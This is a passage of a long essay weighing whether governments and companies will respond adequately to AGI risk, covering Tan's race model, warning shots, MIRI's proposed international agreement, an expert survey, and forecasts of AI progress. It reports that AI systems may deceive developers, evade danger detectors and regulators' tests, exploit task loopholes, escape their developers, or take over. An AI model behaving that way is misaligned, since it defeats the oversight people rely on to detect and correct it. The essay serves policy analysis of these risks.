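Even if the public stays alarmed, countries racing each other may not show restraint. Shah thought the shared danger would discourage a reckless race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first released in December 2025, starts from the same danger but reaches the opposite conclusion.

Tan, a finance scholar, imagines two sovereign states, which he likens to the United States and China, that are both able to deploy AGI. If the first AGI to be deployed is safe, the state that deployed it dominates the other economically and militarily and takes the whole prize. If it is unsafe, both states suffer the same disaster. Call the prize V, the damage to each state D, the cost of deploying C and the probability that the AGI is safe p. A state can expect the following:

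- if it deploys first, pV − (1 − p)D − C;
- if it waits and its rival deploys, −(1 − p)D.

The damage, D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when the state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever pV exceeds C, however large D is.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deploying costs 10 and the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe. The table gives each state's expected payoff for two sizes of disaster.

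| What happens | Damage of 500 | Damage of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| This state deploys first | −30 | −930 |
| This state waits and its rival deploys | −100 | −1,000 |
| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, deploying first beats waiting by 70, even though both states would be better off if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range of prizes for which states race despite expecting to lose by it the "suicide region". With damage of 500, a state would race for any prize above 12.5, but deploying is worth the risk only for a prize above 137.5. With damage of 5,000, the first threshold stays at 12.5 and the second rises to about 1,260, so a worse disaster widens the suicide region.

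In the model, as in Shah's and his critic's views, nobody would run a system that was certain to kill everyone, because they would gain nothing. But with these numbers, a state would go ahead if the AGI had even a 15% chance of being safe. The suggestive but disputed evidence that Shah's critic worried about would not stop it.

### The assumption that carries the result

The damage cancels out only because Tan assumes that a state's waiting doesn't reduce the risk, since its rival will deploy anyway, just as soon and just as dangerously. Tan therefore compares the first row of the table with the second, whereas Shah compared the first with the third and concluded that a slight lead isn't worth the danger.

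A small change to the assumption makes the size of the damage matter again. Suppose that when one state holds back, the other hurries less and does more safety work, so that its AGI has a 90% chance of being safe. With damage of 5,000, the expected loss from waiting is then 500, compared with 930 from deploying first. Waiting is the better choice whenever the damage exceeds 700. Tan assumes that AGI gets safer the longer people work on it, but his comparison holds the deployment date fixed, so it leaves out the benefit of slowing a rival down.

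The opposite change makes the race worse. If a state thinks its rival's AGI has only a 70% chance of being safe, then the worse the possible disaster, the stronger the state's reason to build AGI first. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and suggests it drives AI company heads who say they must lead because they are more careful than their competitors, even though two rivals who both believe this can't both be right.

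Restraint can also hold if neither state has started to race. Tan contrasts his model with one from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which states decide beforehand whether to compete and a large enough danger can make mutual restraint stable. In the example, a state that is sure its rival will hold back can expect −30 from deploying and 0 from holding back, so it holds back too. If it expects the rival to deploy, it deploys first. With damage of 500, racing and mutual restraint can therefore both be stable, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects of the other. With damage below 350, a state would gain more by deploying alone than by holding back, and mutual restraint would no longer be stable. A higher estimate of the damage therefore need not change the choice, as Tan argues, but it can make an agreement possible.

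### Changing the payoffs

Tan proposes a penalty that applies only to the state that deploys an unsafe AGI. In the example where each state suffers damage of 500, a penalty above 350 would make waiting the better choice. The penalty would have to be 1,000 to keep the first state from deploying until the prize justified the damage to both.

Nobody could collect such a penalty after human extinction, so Tan wants the state to hand over the money before deployment, through a bond or an account that an independent custodian controls. The state would lose the money if it deployed the AGI without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. His formula is less strict, because the penalty applies only if the AGI proves unsafe. If the state were certain to lose the money, a penalty above 70 would be enough in the example. Tan concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of a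 global catastrophe. He thinks a smaller sum would still help, and that the full rule suits severe accidents that people survive.

His other proposal is to share the prize. In the example, waiting would be better if the state that came second were guaranteed more than about 44% of the prize. With equal shares, neither state would want to go first, because both would receive the same amount and only the first would bear the burden of deploying. But the winner would have to keep its promise to a state it could then dominate.

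Inspections help early in the race, because a state that can see its rival is years behind has time to be careful. But Tan expects inspections to make the end of the race more dangerous, since a state that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

The players in Tan's model are sovereign, yet his penalty needs an authority above them, and none exists over the United States and China. If the players are instead companies in one country, their government is that authority. The companies would race if left alone, but the government could fine them, license them or stop them, which is what Barnett expects. The model then supports Ben about as well as it supports Anna. It supports Anna more strongly if each government spares its own companies because it fears the other country. Even then, an agreement with inspections and real penalties would change the payoffs,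 which Tan criticizes voluntary pauses for failing to do.

Tan also assumes that the first state to deploy AGI gets all the benefits. That is plausible if the first AGI improves itself so fast that nobody can catch up. But states lose most of their reason to rush if the second one can deploy a similar system a few months later and get nearly half the benefits.

### When a warning shot prompts action

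Tan expects a warning shot to change little by itself. It may convince two rival states that a disaster would be worse than they had thought, but the damage cancels out when each decides how fast to go, and a state that believes it is more careful than its rival would speed up. He thinks a warning shot works only if it is severe enough to lead to penalties or prize-sharing.

An accident could also change the states' choice by making them less confident that their own systems are safe, though in the example their confidence would have to fall below 10%. A more promising effect is on what they expect of each other. If both governments see the same accident, and each knows that the other is frightened, each has more reason to believe that the other will hold back. The accident would then do what Yudkowsky said a fire alarm does, which is to make the danger common knowledge. He doubted that anything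 could do this for the arrival of AGI, but a disaster that kills people and has a known cause is harder to argue about than a program that wins at Go.

Fear can also lead to the wrong response. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957 heightened a fear that most Americans already shared and started a race to catch up. In *People will try to make ASI*, Alice expects a similar race with AI, in which most signs of danger become arguments for building superintelligence before somebody worse does. She also thinks very capable AI will excite its developers, since it is what they set out to build. Ord expects unmistakable signs of AI's power to rouse people, which could be true of the public even if companies respond as Alice expects.

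Developers may respond to a warning by removing the warning without fixing the problem behind it. Alice gives the example of an AI that sets off a danger detector. Its developers have spent too much on it to throw it away, so they keep training it until the detector stops going off. That training may only have taught the AI to evade the detector.

A warning shot is therefore most likely to help if people agree on its cause, those with the power to act don't see it as a reason to hurry, and a remedy for that cause is available. Schubert's point about new technology concerns how frightened people will be, which is only one factor in whether a warning shot helps.

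### With and without a sudden leap

Pessimism about society's response is easiest to defend if AI goes from harmless to overpowering almost overnight, because there would be no warning shots. Yudkowsky gave substantial weight to the possibility that the world would see little until the end, much as most people learned of the atomic bomb from headlines about Hiroshima. But he thought his argument would also hold if many striking results appeared over a period of years. In Hobbhahn's story, AI develops over decades without a sudden leap, and companies and legislators still fail.

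Gradual progress does give society more chances to respond. Suppose each warning shot has a 20% chance of prompting mitigating steps that halve Anna and Ben's shared 40% risk. With only one warning shot, the estimate falls to 36%, close to Anna's. With five, there is a 67% chance that at least one prompts those steps, and the estimate falls to about 27%.

That calculation treats the five chances as independent, which is doubtful. If the first warning fails because companies lobby well or because two states are racing, the second will meet the same obstacles. This is a milder form of the law of continued failure. If people also get used to incidents, each warning is less likely to work than the one before. Someone who expects gradual progress can still hold a view close to Anna's if they think one failure to respond makes the next more likely.

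## The view that the usual responses would not be enough

Someone can agree with Ben that governments and companies will respond to AI risk and still arrive at Anna's 35%, if they think the response will cut the 40% baseline by only an eighth. They think ordinary laws, tests and company safeguards don't solve the kind of problem AI poses, so adopting more of them makes little difference. They can hold this view without believing that the public forgets incidents or that rivals can't hold back.

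### Strong claims about AI, weak claims about society

The best-known version of this view comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave ten reasons for his pessimism in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. The first is that once people can build an AGI capable of science and engineering, it will probably vastly outperform humans, either immediately or very soon afterwards. Schubert pointed out that only one of the ten reasons was about society's response, while the rest were about AI systems. He thought the list worked well as a warning but left out too much to support a prediction of ruin.

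Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds work on AI safety, suspected that MIRI's argument about AI risk was closer to sociology than to computer science, because it relied on people reacting too late, refusing to give up rewards and failing to coordinate. He thought this was a large part of why people found the argument overconfident, since few believe that anyone can predict such things.

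Bensinger (2023), in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*, answered both of them. He wrote that his strong claims concern two problems. The alignment problem is how to make an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. The deployment problem is what to do once somebody can build AGI, when others will soon be able to build it too and some of them will be careless. He discussed society's response late in his list because, he explained, nobody can call a response inadequate before showing what the problem requires. For example, if alignment is easy, it doesn't matter that few people work on it.

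He says he needs only weak claims about society. One is that if fifty large AI companies could use dangerous AGI, at least one would. Another is that humanity doesn't reliably scale up its efforts to match a problem's importance and difficulty.

The claim about the fifty companies can hold even if each one would probably refrain. If each had a 95% chance of refraining, and they decided independently, the chance that all fifty refrained would be only 8%. If each had a 99.9% chance, however, it would be 95%. The number of companies also depends on government policy as well as technology, because a government could license two and shut down the rest. The claim is a modest assumption only for someone who already expects governments to let dangerous AGI spread that widely.

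Moskovitz objected that the deployment problem is part of society's response, since it includes regulation, races between companies and decisions about whether to publish a model. Bensinger accepted that claims about society matter here. He wrote that two people who disagree about how readily Mark Zuckerberg would put the world at risk might disagree about whether a careful AGI project would have eight months or twelve to make the world safe.

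He also conceded that the difficulty of alignment depends partly on society, since society affects what people need an AI to do. If most people would responsibly handle an AGI that could destroy the world, its first owners could give it modest tasks. If they wouldn't, the owners might need it to do something drastic that stops everyone else, which is harder to make safe. Two people who agree about machine learning can therefore give different baseline estimates because they expect different numbers of reckless developers.

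### Unsure about society but fairly sure of disaster

Schubert argued to Bensinger that nobody should be very confident that AI will bring doom, because the outcome depends on how society responds, and nobody knows how it will. Bensinger agreed that there was a tension, and said that this uncertainty was one of the largest reasons he had any hope.

The tension is smaller than it looks if the likely responses don't work well. Suppose the risk is 95% if nobody responds, and an ordinary response would remove a tenth of it. Someone certain of that response would put the risk at about 86%, and someone with no idea whether it will happen can still be confident that the risk is between 86% and 95%. Uncertainty about what society will do lowers the estimate a lot only if some possible responses would be very effective.

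Bensinger thinks such responses are unlikely because many things would have to go right, including some that governments have never done. Yudkowsky made the same point in a discussion that Bensinger quotes. He said he had no detailed theory of how governments would behave, but he doubted predictions of political success greater than any in history. A plan with ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success, has about an 11% chance of succeeding. That calculation assumes the steps are independent, but a government determined enough to complete the first five would probably complete the rest. There may also be more than one workable plan.

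Bensinger gives the example of a public that panics and bans many uses of AI. He thinks this might delay superintelligence by five years, or by twenty if things go amazingly well. But even if superintelligence came in 2055 instead of 2035, he would still very much expect a catastrophe. This is a strong claim about research rather than about society. Someone who thinks twenty more years would probably be enough to solve alignment would consider the same ban highly effective.

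### What would be enough

In a 2021 exchange with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, Yudkowsky wrote that an American effort on the scale of the Second World War would start to gain significant amounts of time, but that he expected nothing close to it. He later became somewhat less pessimistic when he learned that all advanced chips come from one supply chain, which depends on a single manufacturer of the machines that print them. Controlling the chips might then take only as much cooperation as the First World War did.

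The same supply chain is central to a detailed proposal from MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to postpone superintelligence until people can develop it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and draw in nearly every other country. The main terms are as follows:

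- **Training.** Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones need neither.
- **Chips.** The coalition finds existing AI chips and tracks new ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to keep them in a monitored facility.
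- **Research.** Members prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. They check compliance through interviews with researchers, whistleblowers and intelligence work.
- **Enforcement.** Members control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and put diplomatic pressure and sanctions on violators. If these fail, they may disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

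The training limit is low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as it allows. People could still use existing models and develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but nobody could train a new general model at the scale leading companies had already reached.

Scher and colleagues leave open the exact conditions for lifting the restrictions. They suggest waiting until alignment researchers have been solving problems for years and agree on which methods work for superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse, and the first project to resume would proceed under worldwide monitoring.

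### Why cheaper plans might fail

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Voluntary registration of chips by their owners wouldn't be enough either, because each government would suspect the other of hiding chips.

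They want to restrict research because a limit on computing power would gradually stop working as algorithms improve. By one estimate they cite, these improvements cut the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without the coalition's permission. A single invention can also shorten that time. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

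Scher and colleagues argue that governments should not wait until AI development becomes dangerous to stop it, because nobody can reliably predict which model will be the first dangerous one. Once such a model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new models. By then there will also be more chips in more places, perhaps including secret data centres.

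They are equally doubtful about having AI systems do the alignment research. Early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and systems capable enough to solve it may be too dangerous to rely on. As for building defences, they expect at least one new technology, possibly biological weapons, to be much easier to attack with than to defend against. Even where defence wins eventually, as it may in cybersecurity, attackers could have capable AI before defenders have secured their systems.

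These arguments vary in strength. The research argument follows from simple arithmetic if algorithms keep improving at the same rate. The defence argument depends on technologies that nobody has built, such as advanced nanotechnology. Scher and colleagues grant that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race. They prefer an agreement that could last for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. This uncertainty is a good reason to want a pause that governments can extend, but it doesn't show that a shorter one would fail.

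They admit that their plan would delay useful technology, cost the industry money and give up America's lead. It could also expose secrets to inspectors and give governments powers they might abuse, although its proponents think the present course is more likely to lead to authoritarian rule. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these drawbacks. The plan could still fail if a country ran a secret project, or openly broke the agreement and used the chips it already had before others could stop it.

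Scher and colleagues wrote that as of mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They believe the political will would follow if leaders and the public understood the danger. This makes them more hopeful about society than Anna is. They expect ordinary measures to fail but think people could still choose extraordinary ones. In Tan's model, by contrast, two states can understand the danger and race anyway.

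### Whether the rules would tighten in time

If regulators tighten the rules as evidence of difficulty accumulates, as Barnett expects, governments can begin with modest measures and impose the strictest ones only if they are needed. This is attractive because it avoids a long halt that may turn out to be unnecessary.

The usual responses work only if evidence of the danger is visible, and deception could hide it. Suppose 40 of the 100 most powerful models are deceptive, and regulators have a test that catches half of the deceptive models and never flags an honest one. Eighty models pass, of which 20 are deceptive, so a model that passes still has a 25% chance of being deceptive. Regulators who know how much the test misses will remain careful, but those who believe it catches nearly everything will see 80 good results and relax. If later models deceive more skilfully, even more of them will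 pass, so the results will look better even though the danger has grown.

Barnett expects researchers to build deliberately deceptive models, which they could use to measure how much a test misses. Regulators would then have a realistic idea of how far to trust the test, at least for models like those. The disagreement is about whether the result would still hold for much more capable systems. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only when AI is so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are less sure how hard the problem is, but they too think there can be no decisive evidence until sufficiently capable systems exist.

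Today's models provide some support for both sides. Scher and colleagues note that models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it. So developers have noticed the problem early, as Barnett and Shah would expect, but they haven't fixed it.

Regulators would also need the power to act on what they learn. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher. In his model, developers are safe as long as their most capable system stays within the range of abilities they know how to handle. They learn from tests when they are about to leave that range, but the warning is of little use if they can't stop. Much safety research consists of such tests, so it becomes less valuable if a race makes stopping impossible.

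Someone who shares Barnett's optimism therefore has a reason to want parts of the MIRI proposal. A government that knows where the chips are can tighten the rules quickly if the evidence gets worse, and need not order a halt if it improves. Scher and colleagues propose to introduce their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build trust between countries, so people who disagree about the last stage could still agree on the first.

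### Dangers that alignment would not remove

So far the argument has mostly been about AI systems that pursue the wrong aims. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, by which they mean at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- a misaligned AGI takes over;
- a person or group uses an obedient AGI to dominate the world;
- a country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first;
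- a series of AI-driven disruptions weakens society until it collapses;
- people hand over more and more power to obedient AI systems, under pressure from competition, until they no longer control their institutions.

Solving alignment would directly remove only the risk of takeover by a misaligned AGI. It might even make misuse more likely, because an AGI that does what its owner wants is more useful to a tyrant. Even if the first AGI is safe, each of these dangers could arise later with more powerful systems or different people in charge.

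How much this matters depends on how the risk is divided among the five. If each has an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one is about 23%. A perfect solution to alignment lowers that to about 19%, an effectiveness of only 18%. But if misalignment has a 20% chance and the other four have 2% each, the same solution cuts the total from about 26% to 8%, an effectiveness of 70%. Someone at MIRI who thinks misalignment is by far the largest danger can therefore accept the whole list and still care mostly about alignment.

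Technical work alone can't deal with the other four. For example, it won't keep AGI away from everyone who would misuse it, or give China and the United States confidence that neither needs to attack the other. These tasks require laws, agreements and institutional changes, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that these take time, especially in democracies. Companies and governments in a race also have reasons to keep their work secret, which makes public debate harder.

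This is a reason to think that ordinary technical safeguards would leave a good deal of risk, but not that ordinary politics would fail. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard international cooperation, perhaps along with carefully designed deterrence, as a workable alternative to racing, and they don't argue that cooperation has to mean a decades-long halt.

### What 272 experts expected

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge AI risks with and without ordinary efforts to reduce them. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's ratings and reasons. The study ran for three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

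The study covered 24 risks over the following five years. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, or damage to democracy or privacy on a comparable scale.

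Each expert did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they are doing but add no new measures against AI risks. This is close to what a baseline estimate assumes. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

Under business as usual, the panel's average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it was still at least 5% for all 24 and above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. The implied effectiveness of the mitigations is the fall in each average divided by its business-as-usual value.

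| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Implied effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Unsafe competition | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

"Dangerous capabilities" here means abilities such as deception, designing weapons and spreading without permission, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. If an effectiveness of 44% applied to Anna and Ben's 40% baseline, a response that was certain to happen would lower the risk to about 22%. At that effectiveness, Anna's 35% would fit a 28% chance that society makes these efforts. Ben's 5% requires an effectiveness of at least 87.5%. The panel is therefore less hopeful about ordinary measures than Ben, but much more hopeful than Bensinger.

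Saeri and colleagues also report that average severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale. This drop can't be converted into a percentage reduction in harm, because each level stands for roughly a hundred times as much financial damage as the one below it.

Some of the experts explained why so much risk remains. One wrote that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to profit from it, so technical measures alone can't easily stop power from concentrating. This agrees with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's point about social responses. Several experts also doubted that current methods would achieve much against AI that pursues its own goals.

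The 44% is less precise than it looks, partly because Saeri and colleagues deliberately described pragmatic mitigations only briefly. One expert attributed much of the reduction in risk from misaligned AI to slower AI progress. Another counted controls on computing power and compulsory testing before release among the mitigations. These are closer to the MIRI proposal than to a company's ordinary safeguards, so a milder set of measures might reduce risk less than the averages suggest. The researchers didn't ask which measures would work or how feasible they were.

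The same averages can also come from very different opinions. If one expert lowers their estimate of the risk from 40% to 24% and another goes from 3% to zero, their averages are 21.5% before and 12% after, the same as the panel's for dangerous capabilities. The first expert thinks the measures remove two fifths of the risk, and the second thinks they remove all of it. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

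The methods describe no question about how likely either scenario is, so the study gives two conditional forecasts for each risk but no unconditional one. A reader who thinks the two scenarios are equally likely would put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at about 17%, but that figure depends on the reader's view of how society will respond, not the panel's. Readers also can't calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe by treating the risks as independent, because the categories overlap and one event could count under several of them. That method would give 85% for eighteen risks of 10% each.

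All these figures are beliefs, not observed frequencies. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. This matters less for the estimate of effectiveness than for the estimates of risk, because the 44% would not change if the experts exaggerated both scenarios by the same factor.

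The low threshold for a catastrophe is a bigger difficulty. A $100 billion loss in which nobody died would meet it. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. Forecasting tournaments that counted only much larger disasters, such as those that kill 800 million people, produced probability estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

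Measures that prevent many expensive accidents may do little against an AI that could overpower humanity, the case in which MIRI expects ordinary measures to fail. Bensinger could accept every number in the table without changing his mind about extinction. To test his view, researchers would have to ask the same experts about extinction alone and tell them which measures to assume.

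## Whether capabilities will rise too fast for institutions

Barnett and Shah both expect AI to improve gradually enough for people to notice problems and fix them. But gradual progress can still outpace legislation, and two groups of writers disagree about how much time governments will have. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. Two weeks later the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, as electricity did.

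### The case for slow effects

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates these stages with programming. Researchers invented large language models, companies built code editors with them, and some people now use those editors to make simple apps. A later stage would be software tailored to each user.

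Narayanan and Kapoor think something slows AI down at every stage. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but their development took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. Hospitals have reasons to be careful too. The software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of algorithms that make decisions about individuals, and found that most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old.

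Organisations can take even longer to adapt. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. The economist Paul Krugman calls electrification a good precedent, but he gives equal weight to the information technology productivity boom of the 1990s, which ended disappointingly early. These cases are better evidence that there will be a delay than of how long it will last.

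Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society has many chances to shape AI's benefits and harms because these come from using AI rather than from developing it. They explained in their newsletter of the same name that they would expect slow effects even if capabilities advanced quickly. A new model's capabilities, whether disappointing or groundbreaking, are therefore not evidence for or against their view.

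Governments also have some of the laws they need, so they can stop some dangerous AI products without waiting for new legislation. American regulators supervise medical devices and hold AI in aircraft to existing safety standards. When the self-driving company Cruise lost its licence, it fell behind its more careful rival Waymo.

### The case for fast effects

The AI Futures Project replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025 that the most aggressive users will set the pace of adoption, and that the two had looked at the most cautious ones. In one study, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, often without involving their institution, even though hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Companies can be careless too. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler"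 for hours after a poorly tested update, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions once it was back online.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter that such figures don't separate access to AI from reliance on it. Surveys of AI use among doctors, for example, include those who use it to transcribe their notes. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day.

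The 76% and the 12% come from surveys that asked different questions, so they don't contradict each other. A doctor who has checked one treatment plan with ChatGPT counts towards the 76%, even if the hospital doesn't rely on AI to operate. The surveys show that people can start using AI very quickly, but they are much weaker evidence of how quickly people come to depend on it.

A better argument is that a few users matter far more than the rest. The AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the armed forces. AI companies can use a new model as soon as they have it, because they have no factories to rebuild and little regulation to satisfy. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI at least several times a week. In 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor left military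 AI out of their analysis, which is a serious gap if fear of a rival's army stops governments from slowing AI development.

The group also doubts that self-driving cars reveal a fixed limit on how fast AI can improve. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades spent on self-driving cars may only reflect how many examples today's AI needs. One reader objected that people might already have brain circuits that make driving and cycling easy to learn. Even so, teenagers show that decades of practice aren't always necessary, though the comparison can't show when AI will learn as efficiently.

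Their main disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research, as Shah also expects. The AI Futures Project expects this to begin within two to ten years and to lead to systems far more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better AI would still have to wait for drug trials and experiments on economic policy, and to obtain knowledge that organisations have never written down. These are good reasons to doubt that AI would cure every disease in a year, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could become dangerous that quickly, since it could break into computers or deceive its developers without a drug trial. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

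### Dangers that do not wait for adoption

Slow adoption protects people from harms that require widespread use, such as mass unemployment or an economy that can't function without AI. It does little against a system that escapes from the company that built it, or against one person who uses a model to design a virus.

In a second Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that slow adoption by organisations doesn't hold back deliberate misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for it. They also think models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so keeping a dangerous capability secret would not delay its misuse for long.

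Some people put their hopes in resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and recover from them. Governments could, for example, screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully or pay security experts to find flaws in the software that hospitals and power grids use. This approach has some precedent in automated tools that have found software flaws at a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders came to use them as a standard protection.

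But defenders have to adopt new tools too. If a criminal can use a model the week it appears but a small hospital takes three years to update its systems, slow adoption leaves the hospital exposed for longer. Narayanan and Kapoor say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. They also concede that the US government is bad at the legislation, funding and coordination that resilience requires. Even policies that both camps support, such as audits of AI companies, had led to no concrete federal action by May 2026.

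So institutions need to hurry, even on the view that AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor propose improving ordinary policymaking. They fear that restricting what companies may release would take away a great deal of freedom and would fail as soon as a technical advance made powerful models cheap to train.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's account of jobs but rejects their account of catastrophic risks. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this position is coherent because the two sets of arguments have little in common.

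### What both sides accept

In July 2025, members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then brought Narayanan and Kapoor together with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project. The six wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025.

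They agreed that AI will remain a more or less normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", which they defined as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They all thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would be proved wrong if companies developed and deployed it within a decade.

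Both sides also thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might beat human experts on nearly all the benchmarks, or standard tests, that companies were already reporting. Neither would have been surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight in 2029. High scores and slow adoption in those years are therefore poor evidence for either view.

The six authors want governments to require independent audits, protect whistleblowers and hire people who understand AI. They all consider it dangerous for an AI company's systems to improve rapidly in secret, and they want governments to watch for this. Governments could do all of these things without first knowing how fast AI will progress, and most of them would help governments find out.

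### The measurements in 2026

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, provides the best-known measure of how fast AI capabilities are rising. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task can take them before a model fails at it half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this "time horizon" at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every six and a half months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

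METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, based on the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Anthropic estimated roughly four months in June.

By then METR could no longer measure the best models well. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks don't give reliable results above 16 hours. The chart therefore can't show whether progress has since sped up or slowed down.

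Longer tests are expensive and hard to check. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. They still counted the project as part of the "mounting evidence" that agents can do some kinds of work for very long periods without getting stuck.

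Adoption is rising much more slowly than capabilities. The share of American firms using AI went from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau survey data that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it quadruples in those eight months. As Narayanan and Kapoor would point out, the share of firms using AI also doesn't measure how much they use it.

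The most relevant figures for the dispute measure how much AI contributes to AI research, and they come mainly from companies that sell AI. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

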